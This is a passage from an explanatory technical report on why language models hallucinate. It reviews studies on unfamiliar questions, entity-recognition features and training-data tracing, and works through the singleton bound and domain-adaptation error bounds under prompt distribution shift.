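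A rival explanation is that models learn a shortcut that links short distances to walking, and would apply it even if the combination were familiar. The coffee shop comparison supports this, as does an earlier set of questions by Li and colleagues. Across 19 scenarios, each written in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% when the misleading cue was strong to 84.3% when it was weak. The petrol errand also seems to count against the unfamiliarity explanation, because text about people driving to petrol stations must be very common, yet six of the seven models still mostly recommended walking. But few people ask whether to walk there, so the question itself could still be unfamiliar.

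Models answered nearly all of the other new questions in the paired test correctly when the requirement was that a shop be open or offer the right service. This suggests that a new combination alone is not enough to cause errors. But nobody measured how familiar each combination was, and these requirements may come up more often in text than the need to bring a car.

As with the density shortcut for feathers and lead, the two explanations are partly compatible, but they differ on whether more training examples in which the shortcut fails would remove the error. Researchers could test this by training copies of a small model from scratch, varying how many errands in the training text require bringing a vehicle a short distance while keeping the number of ordinary short walks the same. They would then test every copy on errands that none had seen. If errors fell steeply as these vehicle errands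 became more common, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. The shortcut would be the better explanation if errors barely changed but fell when the researchers weakened the link between short distances and walking.

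## What models say when training gave them no answer

A model that fails an altered puzzle often repeats the answer to the original, but many questions have no well-known answer to repeat. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show. The model replied that Sam is a small, yellow, furry dog whose owner is a boy named Jimmy. This reads like a plot summary, but it doesn't describe the show. When a model lacks a fact, it tends to give a typical answer to that kind of question.

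### How a guess takes shape

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known mathematician. The training text contains a huge number of birthdays, so the model gives nearly all its probability to answers that look like dates. The mathematician's name should make one date much more probable than the others, but if training did not link the name to a date, it has little effect, and the probabilities mostly reflect how common each date is in such answers. The software then samples a date from these probabilities, and the model completes the sentence just as it would if the date were correct.

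Guessing a date for a person's birthday reduces the training penalty even when the model has learned nothing about that person. If each date were a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a penalty of log(50,000), or about 10.8. Spreading the probability evenly over only the 365 dates would reduce the penalty to log(365), or about 5.9. To reduce it much further, the model would have to learn people's actual birthdays.

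In some fields, an answer is convincing if it has the right form. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research centre HZI, points out that species names follow a rigid international format, so even a newly coined one should look right at a glance.

Default guesses should vary more across repeated attempts than errors on altered puzzles do. If the probability is spread over many dates, the model will give different answers, like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. A model that confuses an altered riddle with the original is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. But a guessing model would also repeat itself on kinds of question that have one very common answer. Someone who asks only once sees a single fluent answer in either case.

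### Networks far from their training data

The idea that networks fall back on a default is older than its application to chatbots. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied smaller networks, most of which classified images or estimated a quantity from them. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input at all:

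f* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the right answer to example i, and L is the training penalty. The formula does not include the input x. For a classifier trained on pictures that are 70% cats and 30% dogs, f* is a 70% probability of "cat" for every picture.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside some of the networks. In the later layers, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller internal numbers than familiar ones, apparently because the learned weights respond mainly to patterns in the training data. The output then depended mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The researchers calculated what the last layers would output from these constants alone, and it closely matched f*.

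This is surprising because many researchers had expected networks to make erratic and overconfident predictions on OOD inputs. If the training labels are varied, a classifier that falls back on their frequencies becomes less confident. But there were exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network. Only one of the eight datasets was text, and it is unclear whether the same mechanism applies to a question about an obscure person, which may differ from familiar questions only in the name.

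### What fine-tuning teaches about unfamiliar questions

The 2024 study tested a similar idea in a language model. Fine-tuning, a common part of post-training, is further training on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples may require facts that the base model never learned. Kang and colleagues call such examples unfamiliar, and identify them by how badly the base model answers their questions before fine-tuning.

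For such examples, the model can reduce its penalty by learning one "blind guess" that does not depend on the question:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the target answer or reward rule for example i. The formula is almost the same as the one for f*, but it includes only the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model later gives this blind guess to any unfamiliar question.

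To test whether a model's guesses on unfamiliar questions follow the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version, the correct letters were half B and half C for unfamiliar questions, and evenly spread over A to D for familiar ones. If the model can't tell which answer to an unfamiliar training question is right, its average penalty is 0.69 when it gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each, and 1.39 when it spreads probability evenly over all four letters. After this training, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions moved towards half B and half C. When the correct letters for unfamiliar training questions were evenly spread too, the probabilities moved towards an even spread.

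The results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are closer to everyday use. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the right answer to every question, it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model had no way to derive the unfamiliar answers in its training data, so it apparently learned to give a specific answer whether or not it knew the right one. When they replaced those answers with "I don't know", the model abstained more often on unfamiliar test questions. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

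The third version is an important control because it suggests that examples of abstention must match gaps in the particular model's knowledge. Examples that suit one model could teach another to decline questions it can answer, or to guess when it should decline.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when there was no penalty for it.

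In these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned one fairly small base model on a single task at a time. They note that their explanation covers wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. The test questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, so their wording and format were not out-of-distribution. The questions were unfamiliar only because the base model lacked the knowledge to answer them.

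### Signals for known and unknown names

A model needs some internal sign that it lacks a fact to abstain at the right times. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact they asked about wrong.

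The researchers used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Suresh and colleagues applied to typos, and found features that were active almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exist. When the researchers tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training cut-off, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

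Researchers changed the strength of a known-name feature and an unknown-name feature while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every time. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Without the change, the model had declined to answer.

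The changes were about twice the size of the model's own internal signal, and they had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. They show that the features can control abstention, but not how much they normally do. In a better test, researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name feature. Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that the model relies on this feature when it abstains.

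The researchers had found the features using the base model, which its developers had not trained to decline questions. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal for unfamiliar names, which post-training seems to connect to "I don't know". This signal would explain how Kang and colleagues' model could learn to abstain selectively.

The signal also appears to affect recall. Attention heads are parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, and some of them carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads drew less on the name when it was unknown. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them draw less on known names too.

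Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that recognizing a name suppresses this default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a news report on that study, notes that a model might therefore decline questions about obscure people but confidently give false information about famous ones.

We should expect misfires of this kind if the signal depends on the name rather than the fact. A model may have learned a singer's songs but not her birthday, and her name would be familiar in questions about either. Ferrando and colleagues' main test can't show how often this happens, because they left out names the model knew only a little about, for which misfires seem most likely.

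The researchers found another feature in a small Gemma chat model that was stronger just before wrong answers than just before right ones. It separated the two with a score of 0.732, where 0.5 is chance. So the model has some information about its likely errors beyond whether it recognizes a name, but not enough to identify them reliably. It may also fail to use the information it has. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes".

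### From repetition to invention

A model that runs out of facts may repeat earlier text word for word, produce slight variations on it, or write something new and false. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) compared these three behaviours.

In one study's main test, researchers gave models the beginning of a list with more places than there were correct answers. One list was supposed to contain 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The smaller models in the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves. The larger ones gave more correct answers, but also invented more and repeated less. A single Pythia model changed in the same way as it saw more text during pretraining.

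Asking for 25 colours practically forces an error, so the researchers also removed the number and let the models stop at any point. Larger Pythia models still produced fewer repetitions than smaller ones (9.7 versus 16.4) and more inventions (6.2 versus 2.9).

Another test asked about made-up people, such as a manga artist named Haru Tanemura, so every answer was bound to be wrong. Pythia models with fewer than one billion parameters invented about 15% of the items they listed, while larger ones invented over 30%. A larger model has learned more about what manga titles look like, so it can produce new ones where a smaller model repeats itself. This makes the larger model's errors harder to spot than an obviously repetitive list.

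Within a single answer, models also tended to give correct items first, then invented ones, and then repetitions. Sampling tokens more randomly, a common remedy for repetitive text, reduced repetition but led to more inventions and fewer correct answers.

Instructions to be careful did not help much. When Ivgi and colleagues told post-trained models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the models invented more than before. The post-trained version of Llama 3 70B was an exception. It often ended a list early or changed the subject, but a similar share of the facts it did give were false.

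The Pythia results are the easiest to interpret because those models had the same training data and differed mainly in size. But they are base models, not trained to abstain. Results for post-trained models are more mixed. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rejected essentially all of these meetings, while OLMo 7B answered as if 66% of them had happened.

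The same models did worse when the researchers asked for scientific references to support false claims. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of the claims and Llama 3 70B for 73%, and many of the titles did not exist. A model that declines one kind of impossible request may still invent an answer to another. One possible reason is that post-training included more examples of the first kind, but the study did not test this.

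### Tracing errors to the training text

A missing fact is only one reason for a false answer. Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections to see what a model could have learned that was relevant to each error. They distinguish cases where the text contains the right fact, cases where it contains a wrong fact or one taken out of context, and cases where it contains neither. The first two can overlap, because a collection may include both a correct article and a conspiracy theory.

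In one test, researchers asked models to write programs and collected any package names in them that were not in the official Python index. They then searched for each name in text the model had learned from, or might have.

| Model | Text searched | Invented packages found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma, its own training text | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
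| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Between 38% and 72% of the names were not pure inventions. Some belonged to private parts of a larger program, and others were out of date or came from a different programming language. The model had apparently learned a real name and used it in the wrong place. A few may not be errors. For example, programs do import "rest_framework", but the index lists that package under another name.

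Only the OLMo figure comes from a model's published training text. The others use C4 and OpenWebText as stand-ins, so a name the search didn't find may still have been in the real training data. A match also doesn't prove that the model copied the name, since it might have put together an obvious one such as "my_class" by itself.

The results were different for other tasks. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the text searched. More training text would not obviously help with these errors, because the model failed to learn or recall information that was already there. For the impossible meetings, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably weren't repeating a story they had read. The request contained the false premise, and the models filled in the details.

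Summaries provide the clearest evidence that missing data can't explain every error, because the source document is in the prompt. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from the models that summarised best. The model had garbled something in the document in 83% of them and added an outside fact in 17%. Summarising is a different task from answering questions, so the 83% does not carry over to questions about birthdays or senators, but it does show that models still make some errors when given the right information.

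### When generalizing helps and when it invents

A model can be right to give an answer that never occurred in training. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, even if that fact appears nowhere in the training text. But a model can't infer Carol's birthday from other facts about the family. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* to study how much a model has to memorise to avoid false claims.

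They start with a world in which facts follow no rules at all. Out of a very large number of plausible claims, a few are true, and the model sees all the true ones in training. It then gives each claim a score and accepts those above some threshold. Let α be the share of true claims it accepts, β the share of false claims it accepts, and R the information its scores carry per true fact, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When true claims are very rare, β has a lower limit:

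β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α)) / α), where h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)

If R is 2 and the model accepts every true claim, h(α) is zero and β is at least e⁻², or 13.5%. For a birthday with 364 wrong dates, that would mean accepting about 49 of them along with the right one. If the model accepts only half the true claims, the lower limit on β falls to about 0.5%. Moving the threshold can therefore reduce false claims, but only by also rejecting true ones. There is no distribution shift in this argument, since every true claim was in the training data. (Kalai and colleagues derive a different limit from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose prompt appears with an answer exactly once.)

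Xu and colleagues then add rules, such as the one about grandmothers. A rule lets the model reach true conclusions it never saw, and saves it from having to store each one separately. But the rule itself takes up some of the information the model can hold. If the model accepts every fact that the rules can't supply, then

C_rule + C_gen + n log(1/β) ≤ C

Here C is the most information the model can hold about its training data, C_rule is the minimum it needs for the rules, and n is the number of facts that don't follow from them. C_gen is the minimum it needs to hold about which examples it happened to see, given how much worse it does on new ones. Suppose C is 5,000 nats, n is 1,000 and C_gen is zero. Without any rules, β could be as low as e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the rules take up 2,000 nats, the lower limit rises to e⁻³, or 5%.

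The formula gives the best any model could do with its capacity, and real models may do much worse for other reasons. To test whether the competition occurs in practice, Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial data resembling family trees, in which some links between people follow from others. Small and medium-sized models generally made the fewest false claims when the training data contained a balance of basic and derived facts. With more rules to learn, models of the same size accepted more false claims about basic facts. Both effects were weaker in larger models.

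These results agree with the theory, but they could also come from how the researchers set the threshold. They lowered it until the model accepted every true claim, including the derived ones. If a model learned a single derived fact badly, the threshold would have to drop a long way, and many false claims about basic facts would pass, even if the model remembered the basic facts as well as before. Setting the threshold on the basic facts alone would show whether learning rules leaves less capacity for them.

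## How error rates change when prompts shift

A language model makes some errors even when the prompts in use have the same distribution as the prompts in training, so we need to know how many errors occur without a shift to work out how many a shift adds. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit for the case without a shift and keep it in a revised version of their paper in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). The limit helps explain errors in that case but gives little information about errors after the prompts change.

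### Producing answers and judging them

The derivation compares answering a prompt with judging whether a proposed answer to it is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model that judges badly must also answer badly.

They imagine a test of judgment. In half of its items, the prompt and answer come from the training distribution, which the analysis assumes to be free of errors. In the other half, the prompt comes with a plausible wrong answer picked at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The result is

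err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong when each prompt *c* is drawn from a distribution μ. The term err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid", is the share of test items that the model misjudges. V_c is the set of valid answers to prompt *c*, including "I don't know", and E_c is the set of plausible wrong ones. The fraction is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any prompt, and it is small for open questions such as birthdays.

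The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above the test's threshold, 1/min|E_c|, and equals the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the share of training answers they make up.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, while the training distribution always gives the true date. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, so err_iiv is 1/2. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones is 2/364, or about 0.005. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 99.5%, and it is actually 364/365, or 99.7%.

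The proof treats answers above and below the threshold separately. Let K be the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. A wrong answer above the threshold adds more than 1/K to the model's error rate on that prompt. It adds at most 1/(2K) to the misjudgment rate, because wrong answers make up only half the test and are drawn from at least K possibilities. The factor of two comes from the ratio of these bounds.

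Below the threshold, the model errs by rejecting valid answers. Suppose these rejected answers make up 30% of the training answers. A calibrated model then assigns about 30% of its probability to answers below the threshold. Few of these lower-probability answers can be valid, and each valid one has a probability of at most 1/K, so most of the 30% must go to wrong answers.

This step fails if the model is badly calibrated. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training distribution gives a date 90% of the time, this model's miscalibration, δ, is 0.9, and the lower limit on its error rate falls to about zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that avoids hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise abstaining. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which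 pretraining tends to calibrate.

Pretraining keeps δ small because a large δ means the average training penalty can still be reduced. Suppose answers above the threshold make up 60% of the training answers, but the model gives them 70% of its probability, so δ is 0.1. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the penalty at an initial rate of exactly δ. Once training has reached a minimum, no such improvement remains, so δ should be near zero if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

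### The singleton bound

The general inequality is hard to use by itself because err_iiv is difficult to measure. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose prompt appears with an answer exactly once. If ten training examples state birthdays, with five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two obscure people, the singleton rate is 20%. Half of the people appear only once, but the rate is lower because it is a share of the examples.

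With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. In the paper's main example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a base model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

That figure leaves out the correction terms, which matter for smaller collections. With 100 million examples, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0%, less any miscalibration. With one million examples, it is only 7.7%. With 10,000, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so there is no guaranteed minimum above zero.

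Singletons matter to the bound because they indicate how many questions the training data missed. The bound doesn't claim that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong, and the model may well have memorised them. If we remove one training example at random and treat it as a new question, the chance that the remaining examples contain no answer to it is exactly the singleton rate. This rate is therefore a good estimate of how often the model will never have seen the answer to the next question, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

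The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the lower bound on the error rate. The right answers to unseen questions are random and leave no trace in the training data, so they could equally be drawn after training, and no algorithm can do better than chance on them. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training distribution does and spreads the remaining probability evenly. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, this model's error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound could not be raised much.

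Models can make many errors even when the singleton rate is low. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get country capitals wrong and capitals appear many times in training data. But references to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in lists of publications and in other works, and models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

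### Changing how often facts appear

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's earlier (2024) version of the singleton bound, which does not include prompts or abstentions and has smaller correction terms. A "monofact" is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data.

The researchers first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. The training data were 10,000 lines about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers controlled how often lines repeated by drawing the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. Each trained model then generated 10,000 lines. As the share of monofacts (facts that appear only once in the training data) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false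 lines rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

The bound would require 100% errors at the right-hand end if the models were perfectly calibrated, but they were not, and miscalibration rose with the share of monofacts. Miao and Kearns considered using the bound as an equation to predict error rates, but found that the coefficients varied too much with model type, model size and data. Their results are better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for any particular number.

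Bigram models also make some errors because they can't use earlier context. After the genre "drama", a bigram model no longer has access to the title, so it may give the year of any drama in its training data. This makes it a poor model in Kalai and colleagues' sense, like the trigram model that confuses "her mind" with "his mind". The number of training lines was fixed, so less repetition meant more different films to confuse. Part of the rise in errors may therefore come from the greater variety of films rather than their rarity.

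The researchers' second experiment used models closer to modern language models. They invented 10,000 biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job title and employer, and fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2 on them. The share of monofacts ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models hallucinated less and learned faster when more of the biographies repeated. T5 and GPT-2 are small and old by current standards, but they are neural networks that can use a whole sentence, so the bigram model's reliance on only the previous word does not explain this result.

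Miao and Kearns also raised miscalibration, while keeping the share of monofacts the same, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. In the smaller T5 model, with 27.65% monofacts, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. This is consistent with the bound, since greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum hallucination rate. In both GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

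This hallucination rate can fall without the model getting better at answering questions. The models generated biographies freely, with no subject specified, and a model that mostly writes about a few well-learned people will make fewer false statements. When the researchers prompted the T5 model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the late repetition, whereas ordinary training continued to improve it slowly. Miao and Kearns also warn that the repeated facts could appear too often in the model's output.

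Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, so it isn't a fully independent check on their theory. It also doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift, because the researchers changed the training data and tested the models on the same distribution. To measure that effect, they would have had to keep a trained model fixed and change the questions.

### What the inequality implies under a shift

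Kalai and colleagues' analysis uses one prompt distribution, μ, for both training and use, and they say only that error rates may be even higher when the two distributions differ. This remark appears in both versions of the paper, but the *Nature* version omits the paragraph on distribution shift, which contained the question about feathers and lead and the claim that errors often stem from OOD prompts. Its supplement does not discuss shift either. The omission may have been to save space, so it is little evidence that they changed their minds, but the published version does not support the claim about OOD prompts.

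Neither version covers what the inequality implies when the prompts come from a new distribution, ν. The following derivation is this report's own, though it uses only their definitions. Their proof uses μ only to weight the average over prompts, and it would work with any other weights. The inequality therefore remains true if we replace μ with ν everywhere, including in err_iiv and δ.

But training no longer keeps δ small. For each prompt, let *g*(*c*) be the probability that the model gives to answers above the threshold, minus the probability that those answers ought to have. Then

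δ under μ = |Σ μ(*c*) *g*(*c*)|  and  δ under ν = |Σ ν(*c*) *g*(*c*)|

Training pushes the first sum towards zero, and it can do so by letting gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose *g* is −0.05 on familiar prompts, which make up 90% of training, and +0.45 on unfamiliar ones, the other 10%. The average is −0.045 + 0.045, so δ is zero. If the two kinds become equally common in use, δ rises to 0.20 even though the model hasn't changed.

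The larger δ lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate, because the inequality subtracts it. The actual error rate can still be high. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one wrong birthday has an error rate of 100% on that question. It rejects the true date and accepts one of the 364 wrong ones, so 2·err_iiv is 1 + 1/364. The fraction is 2/364, and δ is 1 because the model's answer is never right. The lower limit on the error rate is therefore −1/364.

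So the inequality holds for this model but is useless. The theory explains why a calibrated model that lacks a fact will sometimes guess wrongly. It is also compatible with confident errors on altered puzzles, where the model may put nearly all its probability on the old answer, but it does not explain or predict them.

The singleton bound also depends on the prompt distribution μ. Turing's estimate gives the share of unseen questions among new questions from the same distribution. For example, people whose birthdays the model has never seen might account for 20% of birthday questions in ordinary use but 70% on a family history website. A model that guessed a date each time would be wrong about 70% of the time on that website, although its singleton rate was only 20%. A shift can also lower the error rate, and the same model might make hardly any errors on a quiz about celebrities.

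### A mixture of prompts

We can calculate how a model's overall error rate changes with the mix of prompts if we know its error rate on each kind. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of familiar prompts, 30% of prompts about rare facts and 50% of altered puzzles (these numbers are invented). The next table compares two mixtures of these prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Error rate | Share of first mixture | Errors per 1,000 prompts | Share of second mixture | Errors per 1,000 prompts |
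|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 90% | 18 | 60% | 12 |
| Rare fact | 30% | 9% | 27 | 25% | 75 |
| Altered puzzle | 50% | 1% | 5 | 15% | 75 |
| Total | | 100% | 50 (5.0%) | 100% | 162 (16.2%) |

The overall error rate more than triples, although the model answers each kind of prompt exactly as well as before. Only the frequencies of the prompts change, so this is a pure covariate shift.

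The size of the shift limits how much the error rate can rise. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, is (0.30 + 0.16 + 0.14)/2 = 0.30, so 30% of the prompts have moved from one kind to another. In the worst case, all of them would move from the kind with the lowest error rate to the kind with the highest, a difference of 0.48. The error rate can therefore rise by at most 0.30 × 0.48 = 0.144, or 14.4 percentage points. The actual rise is 11.2 points because more than half of the prompts that moved became questions about rare facts instead of altered puzzles.

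The example also shows why it is hard to say whether errors "often" stem from unusual prompts. Altered puzzles cause 10% of the errors in the first mixture and 46% in the second. Rare facts cause more than half of the errors in the first mixture. If that mixture is also the training distribution, none of the rare-fact errors involves a shift, because the facts are as rare in use as in training.

The error rates within each group may change too. People who ask more questions about rare facts may also ask about rarer ones. If the error rate for the rare-fact group rose from 30% to 45% in the second mixture, the overall error rate would be about 20.0%, a rise of about 15 points, which exceeds the 14.4-point limit. The limit allows only for changes in the groups' shares, so the groups have to be narrow enough for their error rates to stay roughly constant.

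### Bounds from domain adaptation

Researchers studied this problem long before chatbots, under the name domain adaptation. They usually ask how well a classifier trained on one set of inputs (the source) will do on another (the target). *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then used by someone new.

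Their first bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

Here h is the classifier, and ε_S and ε_T are its error rates on the source and the target. D_S and D_T are the two input distributions, and d₁ is twice the total variation distance between them. The functions f_S and f_T give the correct answers for the source and the target. The last term is the average difference between those answers, taken over whichever input distribution makes it smaller. d₁ measures covariate shift, and the last term measures concept shift.

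Unlike Kalai and colleagues' inequality, this one sets an upper limit on the error rate, so in principle it could show that a model is accurate enough to use on new prompts. But the limit is very loose. If the three kinds of prompt in the mixture example all had yes-or-no answers, it would be 5% + 60% = 65%, while the actual error rate is 16.2%. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that no one can estimate d₁ accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions about the distributions.

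Their second bound counts only the differences between source and target that could affect the classifiers under consideration. Leaving out the error from sampling, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

H is the set of classifiers that training could choose from. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the middle term is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in H achieves.

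If h is wrong on a target input, then either the best joint classifier, h*, is also wrong or the two disagree. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. They may disagree more often on target inputs, but the increase is at most the middle term. If h is wrong on 5% of source inputs, the middle term is 18 percentage points and λ is 3%, then h is wrong on at most 26% of target inputs.

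One can estimate the divergence in this bound without knowing any right answers. Ben-David and colleagues train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance, the two sets look alike to classifiers of that type, and if it separates them perfectly, the divergence is at its maximum. Finding the best such classifier usually takes too much computation, so they approximate it. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also warns that these divergences might be hard to estimate.

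The term λ is zero if the source and target follow the same rule and H contains it. But λ can be large even if the inputs are identical. Suppose every right answer flips between "yes" and "no", as when the textbook relabels cats as dogs. For each input, a classifier is then right on either the source or the target, but never both, so its two error rates sum to 100% and λ is 100%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that removing all divergence between the inputs may not be enough.

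The second bound is hard to apply to language models. Its full version includes a term for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of H as measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Even with a VC dimension of 1,000, bringing this term below 0.1 would take about 60 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and a language model with billions of parameters is presumably far more flexible. The theorem also does not apply directly to language models because they write text instead of choosing between two labels.

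### Prompts that training did not cover

The bounds no longer limit the error rate when training gives no information about the new prompts. Ben-David and colleagues do not put it this way, but it follows from their formulas. If the source and target have no inputs in common, d₁ is 2, and the first bound allows an error rate of 200%.

The second bound can still be useful without any overlap, but only if H is restricted. Suppose H contains two rules for getting around town. One is to drive if the distance is over a kilometre. The other is to drive if the distance is over a kilometre or the errand requires the car. If no training example involves a short trip that requires the car, the two rules agree on all the training examples but disagree on every question about a car wash 50 metres away, so the middle term of the bound is 100 percentage points.

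Adding even a million more examples of ordinary trips would not help, because they would fit both rules equally well. Whichever rule the model learns, its training record would be the same if the other rule were correct, so no bound based only on that record can rule out a 100% error rate on the car wash questions.

An assumption about which rules the model can learn can make up for a lack of coverage. If we knew that it could learn only rules that take the purpose of the trip into account, we could eliminate the first rule. People often make such assumptions, for example when they trust a calculator with a sum that nobody has ever typed. But nobody knows in advance which rules a language model's training favours. A total lack of coverage is also an extreme case, because web text does describe people driving to car washes, even if few of them ask whether to walk.

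### Rarity and difficulty

The error rates in the mixture example are invented. Real ones are hard to measure, and rare questions may have higher error rates partly because they are more difficult. A question about an obscure enzyme, for example, may involve technical terms, several similar names and a less reliable answer key. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of common questions and 30% of rare ones. If it would still be wrong on 12% of the rare ones had it seen them in training as often as the common ones, rarity explains only 18 of the 28 percentage points.

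Kang and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar questions cannot separate the effect of a question's rarity from the effect of its difficulty, because their measure would count a common but hard question as unfamiliar. This mattered little for their purpose, which was to predict what a model says when it lacks the answer, but it means that their results do not show how error rates change with question frequency.

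Miao and Kearns avoid most of this problem by inventing the facts. The birthday of an invented person who appears once is not inherently harder to learn than the birthday of one who appears 20 times, so differences in error rate are more likely to come from frequency. However, their biographies are simpler than real text, where a frequent fact also appears in many different sentences and next to related facts, which may help a model learn it.

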